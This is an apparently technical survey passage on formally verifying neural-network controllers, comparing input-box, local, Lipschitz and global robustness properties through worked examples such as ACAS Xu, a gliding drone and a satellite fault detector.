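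For 25%, a search finds counterexamples. In one of them, the own aircraft flies at 1064 feet per second instead of 955, the intruder flies at 765 instead of 1050, and the network outputs "clear of conflict". MathWorks considers this sensible because the aircraft need not do anything to avoid a collision with such a slow intruder. The property is false, but the counterexample does not reveal an error in the network, because the region is too large for one action to be right throughout.

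MathWorks also repeats the 3% check with "strong right" as the expected advice. The advice is the same everywhere in the region, but the verdict is "violated" because that advice is not "strong right".

Limiting how much the scores change cannot replace requiring the same action. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a network that reads handwritten digits and assigns an unclear image a 51% chance of being a 7. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49%, the answer becomes 9, although the scores have hardly changed. If the small change raises it to 91%, the answer is still 7, although the scores have changed a lot. A limit on the score change can accept the first case and reject the second, while the same-action condition does the opposite.

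Casadio and colleagues advise against the same-action condition, partly because it can be impossible to satisfy around two reference inputs at once. If two reference inputs have different correct actions and lie at most 2ε apart in the maximum norm, some input is within ε of both, and no network can choose both actions there. This is a good reason to keep reference inputs away from the borders between actions, but hardly a reason to drop the condition for a controller. The aircraft receives only the advisory, so a change in the scores matters only if it changes the advisory.

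### A limit that shrinks with the input change

With a fixed δ, the limit is the same however small the input change is. A controller may use up the whole of δ when the input moves by a hundredth of ε. Casadio and colleagues call this form standard robustness and compare it with Lipschitz robustness, where the limit is proportional to the distance:

for every x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x) − f(x0)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x0‖.

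Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = L·ε, because ‖x − x0‖ is at most ε. For example, with ε = 0.1 and L = 2, the output may change by at most 0.2 at the edge of the region, and by at most 0.02 when the input changes by 0.01.

Casadio and colleagues point out that the converse does not hold, because a function can satisfy standard robustness and still break the Lipschitz condition for every L. Such a function must have a jump or an infinitely steep slope at x0. A ReLU network has neither, so it always satisfies the condition for some L, but that L may be far larger than an engineer would accept.

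They tested the difference on small networks that classify pictures of clothing and of German traffic signs. They ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table gives the percentage of images for which standard robustness held.

| Training | Clothing | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0 |
| For standard robustness | 65.8 | 24 |
| For Lipschitz robustness | 100 | 97 |

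Lipschitz robustness did not hold for any image on any network. Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps prove a weaker one. The choice of numbers probably contributed to this effect, because with L = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz training used a limit of at most 1, a tenth of δ.

They also consider L the hardest of these parameters to interpret, because it relates a distance between inputs to a distance between outputs. For images, this relation has no obvious meaning. L is easier to interpret for controllers, because for a single input it is a gain, such as newton-metres per radian, and control engineers work with gains all the time. When the inputs have different units, the meaning of L also depends on how one scales them.

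### Where reference inputs come from, and what a percentage means

Engineers can pick reference inputs by hand when they know which situations matter, as in the MathWorks example. More often they take the inputs from training or test data. The result is then usually the percentage of reference inputs at which the property holds.

Suppose a verifier proves the property at 95 of 100 reference inputs and finds counterexamples at the other five. Every input within ε of one of the 95 gives an acceptable output, and each of the other five has at least one input within ε that gives an unacceptable output. The result does not cover inputs more than ε away from all 100. According to ISO, a drawback of local robustness is that the guarantee at one sample does not extend to the others.

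A 95% result also doesn't mean that the network behaves well on 95% of its operating domain. For a network with six input variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and ε = 0.01, each box has sides of 0.02 and fills 0.02⁶ of the domain, or about 6 parts in 100 billion. Together, 400 such boxes cover less than one part in 30 million. The states that occur in operation may also fill only a small part of the domain, but someone would have to show that the boxes contain them.

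If the reference inputs are a random sample from real operation, the percentage of them at which the property holds estimates how often it would hold at a new reference input from the same source. Training inputs are a poor sample for this purpose because the network was fitted to them.

The meaning of the percentage also depends on how it was obtained. Casadio and colleagues distinguish between proving the property at each reference input, searching for counterexamples with an attack program, and testing random points nearby. In their experiments, random points gave 100% for standard robustness. They consider this deceptively high because random sampling rarely hits the few bad inputs in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

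The choice of r also affects the percentage. With r = f(x0), every network scores 100% at ε = 0, because the region contains only x0. If only correct answers count, the score at ε = 0 is the network's ordinary accuracy, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out for classifiers.

### A gliding drone

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) states both region-wide and local properties for one controller. The drone is a simulated plate, seven centimetres long, modelled on the winged seed of *Alsomitra macrocarpa*. It steers by shifting its centre of mass and should glide down a straight line at 45 degrees.

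The controller's six inputs are two velocities, the rate of rotation, the pitch angle, and the horizontal and vertical positions. Every half second it outputs a new position for the centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193 of the drone's length. Higher values make the drone pitch down. The network has hidden layers of six, four and one ReLU neurons and was trained to imitate a PID controller using nine simulated flights.

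Ideally, one would prove that from any starting state the drone eventually stays within some distance y* of the line. No available tool could do this, so Kessler and colleagues wrote five properties of the network alone. With h for the drone's height above the line (negative if it is below), they are:

1. If h ≥ y*, then f(x) ≥ 0.187, which pitches the drone down.
2. If h ≤ −y*, then f(x) ≤ 0.187, which pitches it up.
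3. If −y* ≤ h ≤ y* and the pitch angle is between −0.786 and −0.747, then 0.184 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.19.
4. If 0 ≤ h ≤ y* and the drone is moving fast and pitching down quickly, then f(x) ≤ 0.187.
5. Local robustness holds around each training input.

Properties 1 to 4 apply throughout the range of the training data. Kessler and colleagues wrote the properties in the specification language Vehicle and checked them with Marabou. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which looks for the worst input near each training point and penalises the steepest change in output. They also tested networks from a related project that had used two systems of logic, DL2 and Gödel logic, to turn the properties into penalties.

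The smallest y* for which property 1 could be proved was 46 with ordinary training, 30 with either adversarial training or DL2, and 27 with Gödel logic. For property 2, it was 42 in every case. Horizontal positions in the model range only from about 0.5 to 42, and Kessler and colleagues call regions this wide useless in practice. Property 3 failed for every y* they tried, and property 4 held for every y*.

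The success of property 4 is suspicious. When the drone is more than 30 above the line, property 1 requires the adversarially trained network to output at least 0.187. With a large enough y*, property 4 requires at most 0.187 in some of the same states. Unless Kessler and colleagues tried only smaller values of y*, either the output is exactly 0.187 wherever both properties apply, or the domain contains no states where both apply. If it contains none, property 4 may hold only because it never applies.

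#### The output limit in property 5

Kessler and colleagues wanted to check Lipschitz robustness but could not include the distance ‖x − x0‖ in the formula, so they used a constant limit, L*/ε. A Lipschitz bound would give L*·ε. Their limit is larger by a factor of 1/ε², which is 10,000 for ε = 0.01 and 10 billion for ε = 0.00001. It also gets looser as the region gets smaller, which is the wrong direction.

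As Kessler and colleagues note, the verdicts are still meaningful for standard robustness with δ = L*/ε. They are also right that a counterexample violates Lipschitz robustness with L = L*. But a proof does not show that L* is a valid Lipschitz bound. With ε = 0.01 and L* = 0.001, for example, δ is 0.1, so the output may change by up to ten times as much as the input at the edge of the region. A Lipschitz bound of L* would allow the output to change by at most a thousandth of the input change.

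They tested 16 combinations of ε and L*. In ten of them, δ is 1 or more, which is at least the full range of commands, with or without scaling them to run from 0 to 1. Both networks' 100% pass rates in those ten are therefore very little evidence of robustness. The table shows the percentage of training inputs that passed in the other six. A dash means the check timed out before covering 100 inputs.

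| δ = L*/ε | ε | L* | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 96.1 | 99.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | – | 92.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 17.0 | 23.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | – | 13.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | – | 0 |

When δ is fixed at 0.1, the adversarially trained network's rate stays between 92.5% and 99.7% across a hundredfold change in ε. When L* is fixed at 0.00001, the rate rises from 0 to 100% as ε shrinks from 0.01 to 0.00001. This rise cannot be attributed to ε alone, because δ grows from 0.001 to 1 at the same time.

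Such a weak dependence on ε is odd for a robustness property. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.1, the property fails only if the network's output changes by more than 1,000 times as much as its input. The printed Vehicle code may explain this, because it compares the network's output with the PID controller's command in the training data, not with f(x0). If this is the code that ran, many of the failures are probably errors in imitating the PID controller, and the percentages mainly measure how well the network fits its training data. The printed code also checks only one direction, so an output far above the PID controller's command would pass.

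For ordinary training with δ = 0.1, the rate rises from 96.1% to 98.5% as ε grows. On the same set of inputs, it could not rise, because any reference input that passes with the larger ε must also pass with the smaller one. Some checks timed out, so the two figures probably cover different sets of training inputs. The small advantage of adversarial training in the table is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness.

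Kessler and colleagues also analysed the closed loop with another tool, CORA. They fixed five of the six starting values and let the starting height vary from 1.43 to 4.29. They verified that the drone was always within 2 of the line after 20 seconds with the adversarially trained network, but could not verify this for the ordinary network. They caution that the difference may partly reflect how well each network had learned its task.

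### Fault detection on a satellite

Longuet and colleagues applied the same-action condition to a fault detector rather than a controller. The detector checks for signs that a satellite's reaction wheel may soon fail. Reaction wheels are motor-driven spinning disks that turn the satellite. The detector uses two small networks, each with one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons, which take histograms of changes in friction as input. Each network detects one type of fault and outputs either no fault or one of three levels of urgency.

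The property requires the class to stay the same when noise, missing data or a drifting sensor alters the measurements. Longuet and colleagues tested only measurement series that the networks had classified correctly, so the networks' outputs matched the correct outputs.

The disturbances affect the raw measurements, but the networks receive histograms, and the group knew of no tool that could analyse the Python code that computes them. So the group disturbed each series ten times, took the lowest and highest value in each histogram bin, and used Marabou to check the box these ranges define. They acknowledge that this box can leave out histograms that a real disturbance would produce and include others that cannot occur. A proof for the box therefore does not guarantee robustness to the disturbance.

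Rescaling the measurements by more than 2% often changed the class. The networks did better when the group ignored the urgency level and checked only whether the networks still detected the fault. An engineer could relax the condition for ACAS Xu in a similar way, by accepting a strong right turn in place of a weak one but still rejecting "clear of conflict".

The group also looked, without using a reference input, for larger regions in which the class is certain. They described each region by limits on the histogram's bins, on a weighted sum of the bins and, in one case, on local averages. They could prove such regions for three of one network's four classes but found none for the other network.

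## What each kind of property implies about the other

A controller can satisfy an input-box property and fail local robustness, or the reverse. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the first case. For x between −1 and 1, let

f(x) = 10·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 10·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The output is 0 up to x = 0.4, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5, and then stays at 1. The input-box property with Y = [0, 1] therefore holds over the whole domain. At the reference input 0.45 the output is 0.5, but within ε = 0.05 it falls to 0 on one side and rises to 1 on the other, so local robustness fails there for every δ below 0.5. If x is a position reading with an error of up to 0.05, a plant standing still at 0.45 may receive any command from off to full power.

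Conversely, a controller that always outputs 5 is locally robust at every reference input, for every ε, with δ = 0, but it violates the output bound Y = [0, 1] at every input.

The steep stretch in the two-unit controller is easy to miss. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, local robustness fails only at reference inputs between 0.36 and 0.54, so about 91% of reference inputs drawn at random from the domain would pass. The failure also may not be a defect, because a controller that turns a heater on has to change its output somewhere, and its designers may have wanted the change to happen between 0.4 and 0.5.

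### Local robustness written as an input-box property

In logical form, local robustness around the network's own output is an input-box property with a small box. The input box contains the inputs within ε of x0 (the ε-box of x0), and Y contains the outputs within δ of f(x0). For the two-unit controller with x0 = 0.45, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, it reads

for every x with 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, 0.4 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.6.

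To produce this, one runs the network once at x0 and writes the resulting number into the query. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, uses the same form for what aviation engineers call local stability. The input z ranges over a 5% box around x0, each output i has a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i that depend on x0, and the property holds if

max(f_i(z) − u_i, l_i − f_i(z)) ≤ 0 for every z in the box and every output i.

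The rewriting works because x0 is fixed. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* explains that a suspected counterexample can then be checked with one run of the network. Global robustness does not fit the form because its counterexamples are pairs of inputs, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as notoriously more computationally demanding to verify. Lipschitz robustness around x0 does not fit either, because the set of allowed outputs changes with x.

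In practice, the two kinds of property differ in where their sets come from. For an input-box property, engineers take the box from the operating domain or a hazardous situation, and Y from what the plant can tolerate. For local robustness, x0 usually comes from data, and the centre of Y comes from the network under test.

Retraining therefore changes the local robustness requirement but not the output limits in an input-box property. If δ = 0.1 and retraining moves f(0.45) from 0.5 to 0.9, the allowed outputs move from [0.4, 0.6] to [0.8, 1.0], so a network that passes both before and after retraining has met two different requirements.

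### From output limits to local robustness

Suppose a verifier has proved that a ≤ f(x) ≤ b for every x in a box B, and let w = b − a. Take any x0 whose whole ε-box lies inside B. For every x in that ε-box, f(x) and f(x0) both lie between a and b, so they differ by at most w. Local robustness therefore holds at x0 with δ = w. (For a network with several outputs, w is the largest of the widths.)

Knowing f(x0) improves this a little. The output can then rise by at most b − f(x0) and fall by at most f(x0) − a, and the larger of these is at least w/2. The two-unit controller at 0.45 attains that best case. The limits give δ = 0.5, and the output does change by 0.5.

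A δ this large is rarely useful. The wrench's torque limits are 0.5 newton-metres apart, so they give a δ between 0.25 and 0.5, but an engineer might want 0.02. Reducing ε does not help, because the proof uses ε only to keep the inputs inside B. Limits 0.02 apart would give the desired δ, but they would force the controller to output nearly the same torque over the whole operating domain. Limits that narrow make sense only on a small box, and proving them there requires the same kind of query as local robustness.

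### From local robustness to output limits

The other conversion needs many reference inputs. Choose x_1, …, x_N so that every input in the domain lies within ε of at least one of them. Suppose that at each x_j

- local robustness holds with tolerance δ_j, and
- a + δ_j ≤ f(x_j) ≤ b − δ_j, so the output lies at least δ_j inside the limits.

Local robustness around reference inputs can imply an output bound over the whole domain. Suppose every x in the domain is within ε of some reference input x_j, and local robustness guarantees that f(x) differs from f(x_j) by at most δ_j. If f(x_j) − δ_j ≥ a and f(x_j) + δ_j ≤ b for every j, then a ≤ f(x_j) − δ_j ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x_j) + δ_j ≤ b, so the output stays between a and b for every x in the domain.

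Checking the second condition takes one run of the network per reference input. The conclusion would be false without this condition, and the controller that always outputs 5 is a counterexample.

For the two-unit controller and ε = 0.05, the 20 reference inputs −0.95, −0.85, …, 0.95 cover the domain. At 19 of them the output does not change within the ε-box, so δ_j = 0. At 0.45, the output is 0.5 and δ_j = 0.5, so the output stays between 0 and 1 within the box. The conversion thus proves that the output always lies in [0, 1]. A single δ for all 20 inputs would have to be 0.5, and the conversion would then prove only that the output lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

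The result also depends on where the grid of reference inputs lies. If the reference inputs are −1, −0.9, …, 1 instead, one of them is 0.4, where the output is 0. The output rises to 0.5 at the edge of the ε-box, so δ_j must be 0.5, and local robustness then allows outputs down to −0.5. The output limits still hold, but local robustness no longer implies them.

Local robustness allows the output to change in both directions, even where it can only rise. This matters for any controller that often gives its maximum command. If the wrench's network outputs −0.5 at a reference input, there is no margin, and the conversion to output bounds fails there unless δ_j = 0. If the domain is already divided into small boxes, it is better to prove a ≤ f(x) ≤ b on each box directly.

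### The cost of covering a domain

If each of the n inputs is scaled to run from 0 to 1, covering the domain with ε-boxes, each 2ε wide, takes ⌈1/(2ε)⌉ reference inputs in each direction and ⌈1/(2ε)⌉ⁿ in total.

| Number of inputs | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 312.5 million |
| 6 | 1 million | 15.6 billion |

No other arrangement covers the domain with fewer boxes for these values of ε. With five inputs and ε = 0.05, for example, each box fills one part in 100,000 of the domain, so at least 100,000 boxes are needed.

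Smaller boxes are quicker to check, but covering the whole domain with them takes longer because many more are needed. *Reluplex* includes local robustness checks at five reference inputs of one ACAS Xu network. At one of these, the proof took 1,331 seconds for ε = 0.05 and 6 seconds for ε = 0.01. If every box took as long as this one, and each of the network's five inputs had a range of 1, covering the domain would take about four years with the larger boxes and 59 years with the smaller ones. At a second reference input, the proofs took 99 seconds and 1 second, so covering the domain would take about four months and ten years, respectively. Current verifiers are much faster than the 2017 Reluplex prototype, but the number of boxes they would need grows just as quickly as ε shrinks.

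#### Covers that researchers have completed

Some groups have covered a whole domain by keeping the number of dimensions low. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) verified a network that estimates a camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from a simulated picture of a road. The picture has 1,024 pixels, so a direct cover with ε = 0.05 would need 10¹⁰²⁴ boxes. But the offset and angle determine the picture, so Yang and Rinard divided the ranges of these two quantities into 960,000 cells. For each cell, they computed the range of every pixel, and then the network's smallest and largest outputs over the resulting box. Each cell also fixes the true offset and angle to within 0.1, so comparing these true values with the network's outputs gives a bound on its error.

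The computation took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the error in the estimated offset never exceeds 12.66, on a scale from −40 to 40, and stays below 2.65 in 99% of the cells. Sampling found errors as large as 9.12, so the overall bound is not very loose. The method requires an exact model of how the camera forms its picture, which is available for a simulated road with painted lines but rarely for a real one.

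Yang and Rinard also varied the cell size and found that the total time was lowest at a side length of 0.2. Smaller cells increased the total time because there were more of them, and larger cells did so because each one was much harder to solve.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* describes a cover for collision avoidance whose boxes follow the grid of the original lookup table. The full grid has five inputs and 36.8 million boxes, but fixing the speeds of both aircraft left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. On each box, the network must give only advisories that the table can give. A fast bounding tool took about a quarter of an hour, and slower solvers then took 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network, to work on the boxes it had left undecided. Where the proof fails, the aircraft uses the table entry instead of the network.

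Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, build a similar system by running the networks at every grid point, which is 53,792 points for each network with three inputs and about 4 million for each with four. This needs no verifier, but as they note, it establishes agreement only at those points, whereas the boxes also cover the inputs in between.

A uniform grid divides the flat parts of a controller as finely as the steep ones. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) instead splits a box only where the computed output bounds reach furthest beyond the outputs found by sampling. For a small network with two inputs and two outputs, 280 cells were enough to estimate the region of possible outputs with 1.8% excess area. A verifier that splits boxes this way can prove an input-box property without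 reference inputs. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes an industrial version from Collins Aerospace that proves an error limit region by region and refines the regions where the proof fails. This version too is meant for networks with few inputs.

With more inputs, one can stop trying to cover the whole input region and let the data determine which parts to check. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) groups inputs whose correct answers are known, and splits the groups until each contains only one answer. A verifier then checks each group's region for inputs to which the network gives a wrong answer. The regions vary in size with the data, so they don't need a common ε, but the gaps between them remain unverified.

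### Which property to rely on

An engineer who wants to know whether the controller can ever give a forbidden command needs an input-box property, mainly because it covers every input in the box. This coverage matters because a network in use will very probably meet inputs unlike any known ones, as *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* argues. The guarantee is also useful to people who know nothing about the network. For example, the designer of the wrench's motor can rely on a proven torque limit without asking which reference inputs the verification used.

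Local robustness addresses the concern that a measurement error of up to ε might change the command by more than δ. Engineers can check it without knowing the correct command, and it can restrict the output to a much narrower range than any limit that has to suit the whole operating domain. It also doesn't require a description of that domain. According to SoS-VO's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, engineers commonly approximate the domain by the ranges of the training data. Those ranges can include impossible combinations of inputs, whereas a reference input from a flight log did occur, and for a small ε the inputs around it are usually plausible too.

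Small boxes can also be feasible to verify when large ones are not. The Reluplex prototype could not settle property 7, which covers a very large box, but it could narrow down the largest ε for which local robustness held at a given reference input. At one of the five reference inputs tested, that value lay between 0.025 and 0.05.

The two-unit controller needs both kinds of proof. The output limits protect the motor from an excessive command, but only a local check near 0.45 would detect that a small sensor error can switch the motor between off and full power. For a controller with two or three inputs, it may be practical to cover the domain with small boxes and prove narrow limits specified separately for each box. By the first conversion, limits of width w on a box also prove local robustness at its centre with δ = w.

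## Closeness between every pair of nearby inputs

To check local robustness, an engineer has to choose reference inputs, but nobody knows in advance exactly which measurements a machine will produce. Checking each measurement as it arrives is rarely possible either, because the proof takes too long for most practical systems, as Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, point out. Global robustness does without reference inputs. For an input box D, usually the operating domain, it requires that

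for every x and x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ δ.

This amounts to local robustness around the network's own output at every point of D at once, counting only changes that stay inside D.

The two-unit controller, whose output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0.4 and x = 0.5, shows that global robustness is stricter than local robustness. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, about 91% of randomly chosen reference inputs pass the local check. Global robustness fails because the inputs 0.42 and 0.47 give the outputs 0.2 and 0.7. For this ε, it holds only if δ is at least 0.5.

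### A property of two evaluations

One run of the network is enough to show that a torque is outside its limits. In the example above, however, the outputs 0.2 and 0.7 are each acceptable alone and violate the property only together. Computer scientists call a property that relates several runs of the same program a hyperproperty. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* defines a hyperproperty of a network using two sets. One set contains the combinations of inputs to compare, here all pairs in D at most ε apart. The other contains the acceptable combinations of inputs and outputs, here those whose outputs are at most δ apart. Global robustness is a "2-safety" property, meaning that two runs always suffice to show a violation.

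Monotonicity is also a hyperproperty. Refuting the claim that a cooling tower's fan never slows down when the temperature rises requires two temperatures and the fan speed at each.

### Global robustness and the Lipschitz constant

A number L is a Lipschitz constant of f on D if

for every x and x′ in D, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖∞.

Such an L gives global robustness for every ε at once, with δ = L·ε. As with local robustness, the converse fails.

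The smallest Lipschitz constant of the two-unit controller is 10. For ε = 0.05 this gives δ = 0.5, which is exact. For ε = 0.5 it gives δ = 5, although the output never changes by more than 1. The second bound is too large because the calculation applies the steepest slope to the whole domain, and only 5% of the domain is that steep.

Alsmeier and colleagues run into this problem when they certify a network that replaces an MPC. Their approach combines Lipschitz constants with the density of the training data. The underlying reasoning is short. Suppose the network's error is at most e at every sample, every input lies within r of a sample, and the network and the MPC have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_M. Between samples each of the two can drift by at most its own constant times r, so the error is nowhere larger than

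e + (L_f + L_M)·r.

They then design the MPC to tolerate an error of this size as a disturbance on the command. The difficulty is the amount of data required. If both constants are 10, the network has no error at the samples and the permitted error is 0.02, then r can be at most 0.001. With two inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, this takes 250,000 samples, and with six, more than 10¹⁶. Alsmeier and colleagues suggest dividing the domain into parts in future work to reduce the conservatism of global Lipschitz bounds.

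### What many small steps add up to

It is tempting to think that a controller whose output changes little at every small step cannot stray far overall. Global robustness does imply a limit on the total range, but usually a poor one. Take any two inputs in a box whose longest side is d. The straight line between them stays inside the box, and one can walk along it in ⌈d/ε⌉ steps of at most ε each. Each step changes the output by at most δ, so the two outputs differ by at most

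⌈d/ε⌉·δ.

The number of inputs does not matter here, because in the maximum norm all of them can move at the same time.

Suppose the wrench's inputs are scaled from 0 to 1, and its network is globally robust with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.02 newton-metres. The walk across the domain takes up to 100 steps, so the torque could vary by up to 2 newton-metres, four times the width of the permitted range. For the two-unit controller with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 20 and the true range is 1.

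The bound cannot be improved without further information, because a controller with a constant slope of δ/ε reaches it whenever d is a whole multiple of ε. It limits the spread of the outputs but not their location, so a controller that always outputs 5 satisfies the property with δ = 0. Evaluating the controller at the centre of the box supplies the location, since every output must lie within ⌈d/(2ε)⌉·δ (1 newton-metre for the wrench) of the value there. If the requirement is a torque limit, it is better to prove that limit directly.

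### Where two actions meet

For a controller that picks among actions, the obvious global property is that any two inputs in D within ε of each other lead to the same action. No useful controller has this property. The argument needs three premises:

1. The controller chooses action A at some input a in D and a different action B at some input b in D.
2. The straight line from a to b lies in D.
3. Any two inputs in D within ε of each other lead to the same action, for some ε above zero.

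We can divide the line into steps no longer than ε. By premise 3, the controller still chooses A after the first step, and therefore after the second, and so on up to b. But at b it chooses B. The premises contradict each other, so at least one is false.

This problem does not depend on the controller being a neural network or being continuous, and a lookup table has it too. Making ε smaller does not help because it only adds steps. Giving up premise 1 leaves a controller that always does the same thing.

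Premise 2 always holds in a box, but some domains have gaps. Some earlier work on fairness compares only inputs that agree on every categorical feature, such as gender. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) object in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that this doesn't allow two answers that depend only on continuous inputs, which is the normal case in robustness. The cooling tower's temperatures also have gaps, because they come in tenths of a degree. With ε = 0.05 degrees, the property holds only because no two different readings are within ε of each other, so there is nothing to compare. With ε = 0.1, each reading is within ε of the next, which connects the whole range again, and the contradiction returns.

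The property therefore has to be weakened. Researchers have done this by comparing scores, by exempting some inputs and by permitting some changes of action.

### Comparing scores

*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* applies the limit to the scores used to choose an action. For any two inputs in D within ε of each other, each action's score must differ by less than δ. Two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can satisfy this property, because their scores may be almost equal even though the actions are ranked differently.

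The action may still change, but only where the best action leads the runner-up by at most 2δ. Within ε of x, the best action's score can get worse by at most δ and a rival's can improve by at most δ, so an action that leads by more than 2δ at x remains the best. If the network's lead rarely exceeds 2δ in operation, a proof about scores protects very few decisions.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, make the lead part of the property. For each class, they look for the smallest lead above which a given kind of change never alters the classification. Their verifier, VHAGaR, tightens lower and upper bounds on this value and can stop at any time. With a limit of three hours, the gap between the bounds averaged 1.9, against 154.7 for Marabou. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, VHAGaR found the exact lead above which blackening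 a small square in the middle of the image cannot turn a 2 into a 3. The upper bound is the useful one for safety, because the proof covers every input whose lead is at least that large.

### Exempting inputs with low confidence

Athavale and colleagues define the network's confidence as the largest of its softmax shares, which add up to 1. For a threshold κ, they require that

for every x and x′ in D within ε of each other, if the confidence at x exceeds κ, the network chooses the same action at both.

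This property can hold for a network that uses several actions. Two actions tie on a border, so neither can have a share above 0.5. If κ is at least 0.5, the property requires every input with a confidence above κ to lie at least ε away from any border. Inputs in a strip on each side of the border must therefore have a confidence of at most κ.

The experiments used small networks, with up to 50 neurons, trained on four public data sets about people. For the network that rates credit applicants, verification found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75, even for large ε. The other three networks passed at every threshold above 0.5, and each query took at most 50 seconds.

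The method loses precision as the number of actions grows, because it replaces softmax with an approximation made of straight pieces. With n outputs, the error in the confidence is at most

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)²,

plus a small term for the pieces. This is 0 for two outputs, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. To certify a controller with five actions at κ = 0.9, one would have to prove the property for the approximated network at about 0.57. Since the guarantee also requires an approximated confidence above 0.5, thresholds below about 0.83 are out of reach.

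For a controller, the exemption is the larger problem. A bank can pass a doubtful application to a clerk, but the wrench needs a command every millisecond, and a collision-avoidance system must always issue an advisory. Unless the software has a safe fallback for low-confidence inputs, the property does not cover the situations where a small error is most likely to change the action.

Confidence is also easy to manipulate. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change any action but makes the shares almost equal, so the network is never confident and satisfies the property without any comparison. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that low-confidence networks pass vacuously, but argue that nobody should want an accurate network with low confidence. That is reasonable if someone separately checks that the confidence matches how often the network is right.

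*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, by some of the same researchers, finds that the 2024 property can fail even for networks that seem secure. If the network is 95% confident of one action at x and 51% confident of another at x′, the pair is a counterexample. The newer, "symmetric" property requires the same action only if the confidence exceeds κ at both inputs, so this pair passes. The symmetric property is easier to satisfy and still makes sense if a person handles the low-confidence answers. In a controller, however, it would allow a sensor error to replace a high-confidence command with a low-confidence one, which the plant would still carry out.

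A related proposal gives the network an extra output that means "not robust here", and exempts a pair of inputs from the closeness requirement if the network produces that output for either input. The surrounding software can at least use this output to determine when to use the fallback.

### Permitting some changes of action

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also define a targeted version, in which a small change must not lead to one particular class. A designer might accept that the network mistakes a dog for a cat but not for a truck. This version still exempts inputs with a small lead, but the exemption is unnecessary for two actions whose regions are more than ε apart. The argument about borders doesn't rule out such pairs, since it shows only that some two regions meet. For a fan with four speeds, one could require that inputs within ε of each other never give speeds more than one setting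 apart.

This does not work for every controller. If the controller should advise a right turn for an intruder slightly to the left and a left turn for one slightly to the right, the advice has to switch somewhere in between. Separating the two turns with a strip of "clear of conflict" would put the worst advice where the intruder is straight ahead. ACAS Xu instead uses a different network for each previous advisory, and each network tends to repeat that advisory. The networks still have borders between advisories, but the borders can differ from one network to another, so a small change in the measurements need not reverse the advice to an aircraft that has started to turn right.

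### Verification with two linked copies

To prove global robustness, a verifier can analyse two copies of the network side by side, one receiving x and the other x′. In the 2017 paper, the verifier searches for an x and x′ at most ε apart for which some score differs by δ or more. If no such pair exists, the property holds.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* shows how to turn this into an ordinary input-box property. A small hand-built network takes an input x and a shift τ, with each component of τ between −ε and ε, and produces the pair x and x + τ, moved back into D if necessary. Each goes into its own copy of f, and another hand-built network computes

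δ − ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞.

Global robustness holds if this number is never negative. The combined network has twice as many inputs as f, so it has twelve for the wrench.

Doubling the network accounts for only part of the extra computation. Many ReLUs are always on or always off over a small box around a reference input, so the verifier can treat them as linear, but few are over a whole domain. In 2017, Reluplex could check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

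#### Why the copies need links inside

Wang and colleagues use a network with two inputs to show what goes wrong if the copies are connected only at their inputs and outputs. It computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂), f(x) = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

for inputs between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.1, the output can change by exactly 0.2.

A verifier that bounds the copies layer by layer finds that h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1.5 in each copy. Each copy's output then also lies between 0 and 1.5. The verifier can only conclude that the two outputs differ by at most 1.5, because these bounds no longer reflect that the inputs were close.

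Wang and colleagues therefore track the difference between the copies at every neuron. Before their ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ can each differ by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. The change in a ReLU's output always lies between zero and the change in its input, so the final output can differ by at most 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. This bound is 1.5 times the true value instead of 7.5 times.

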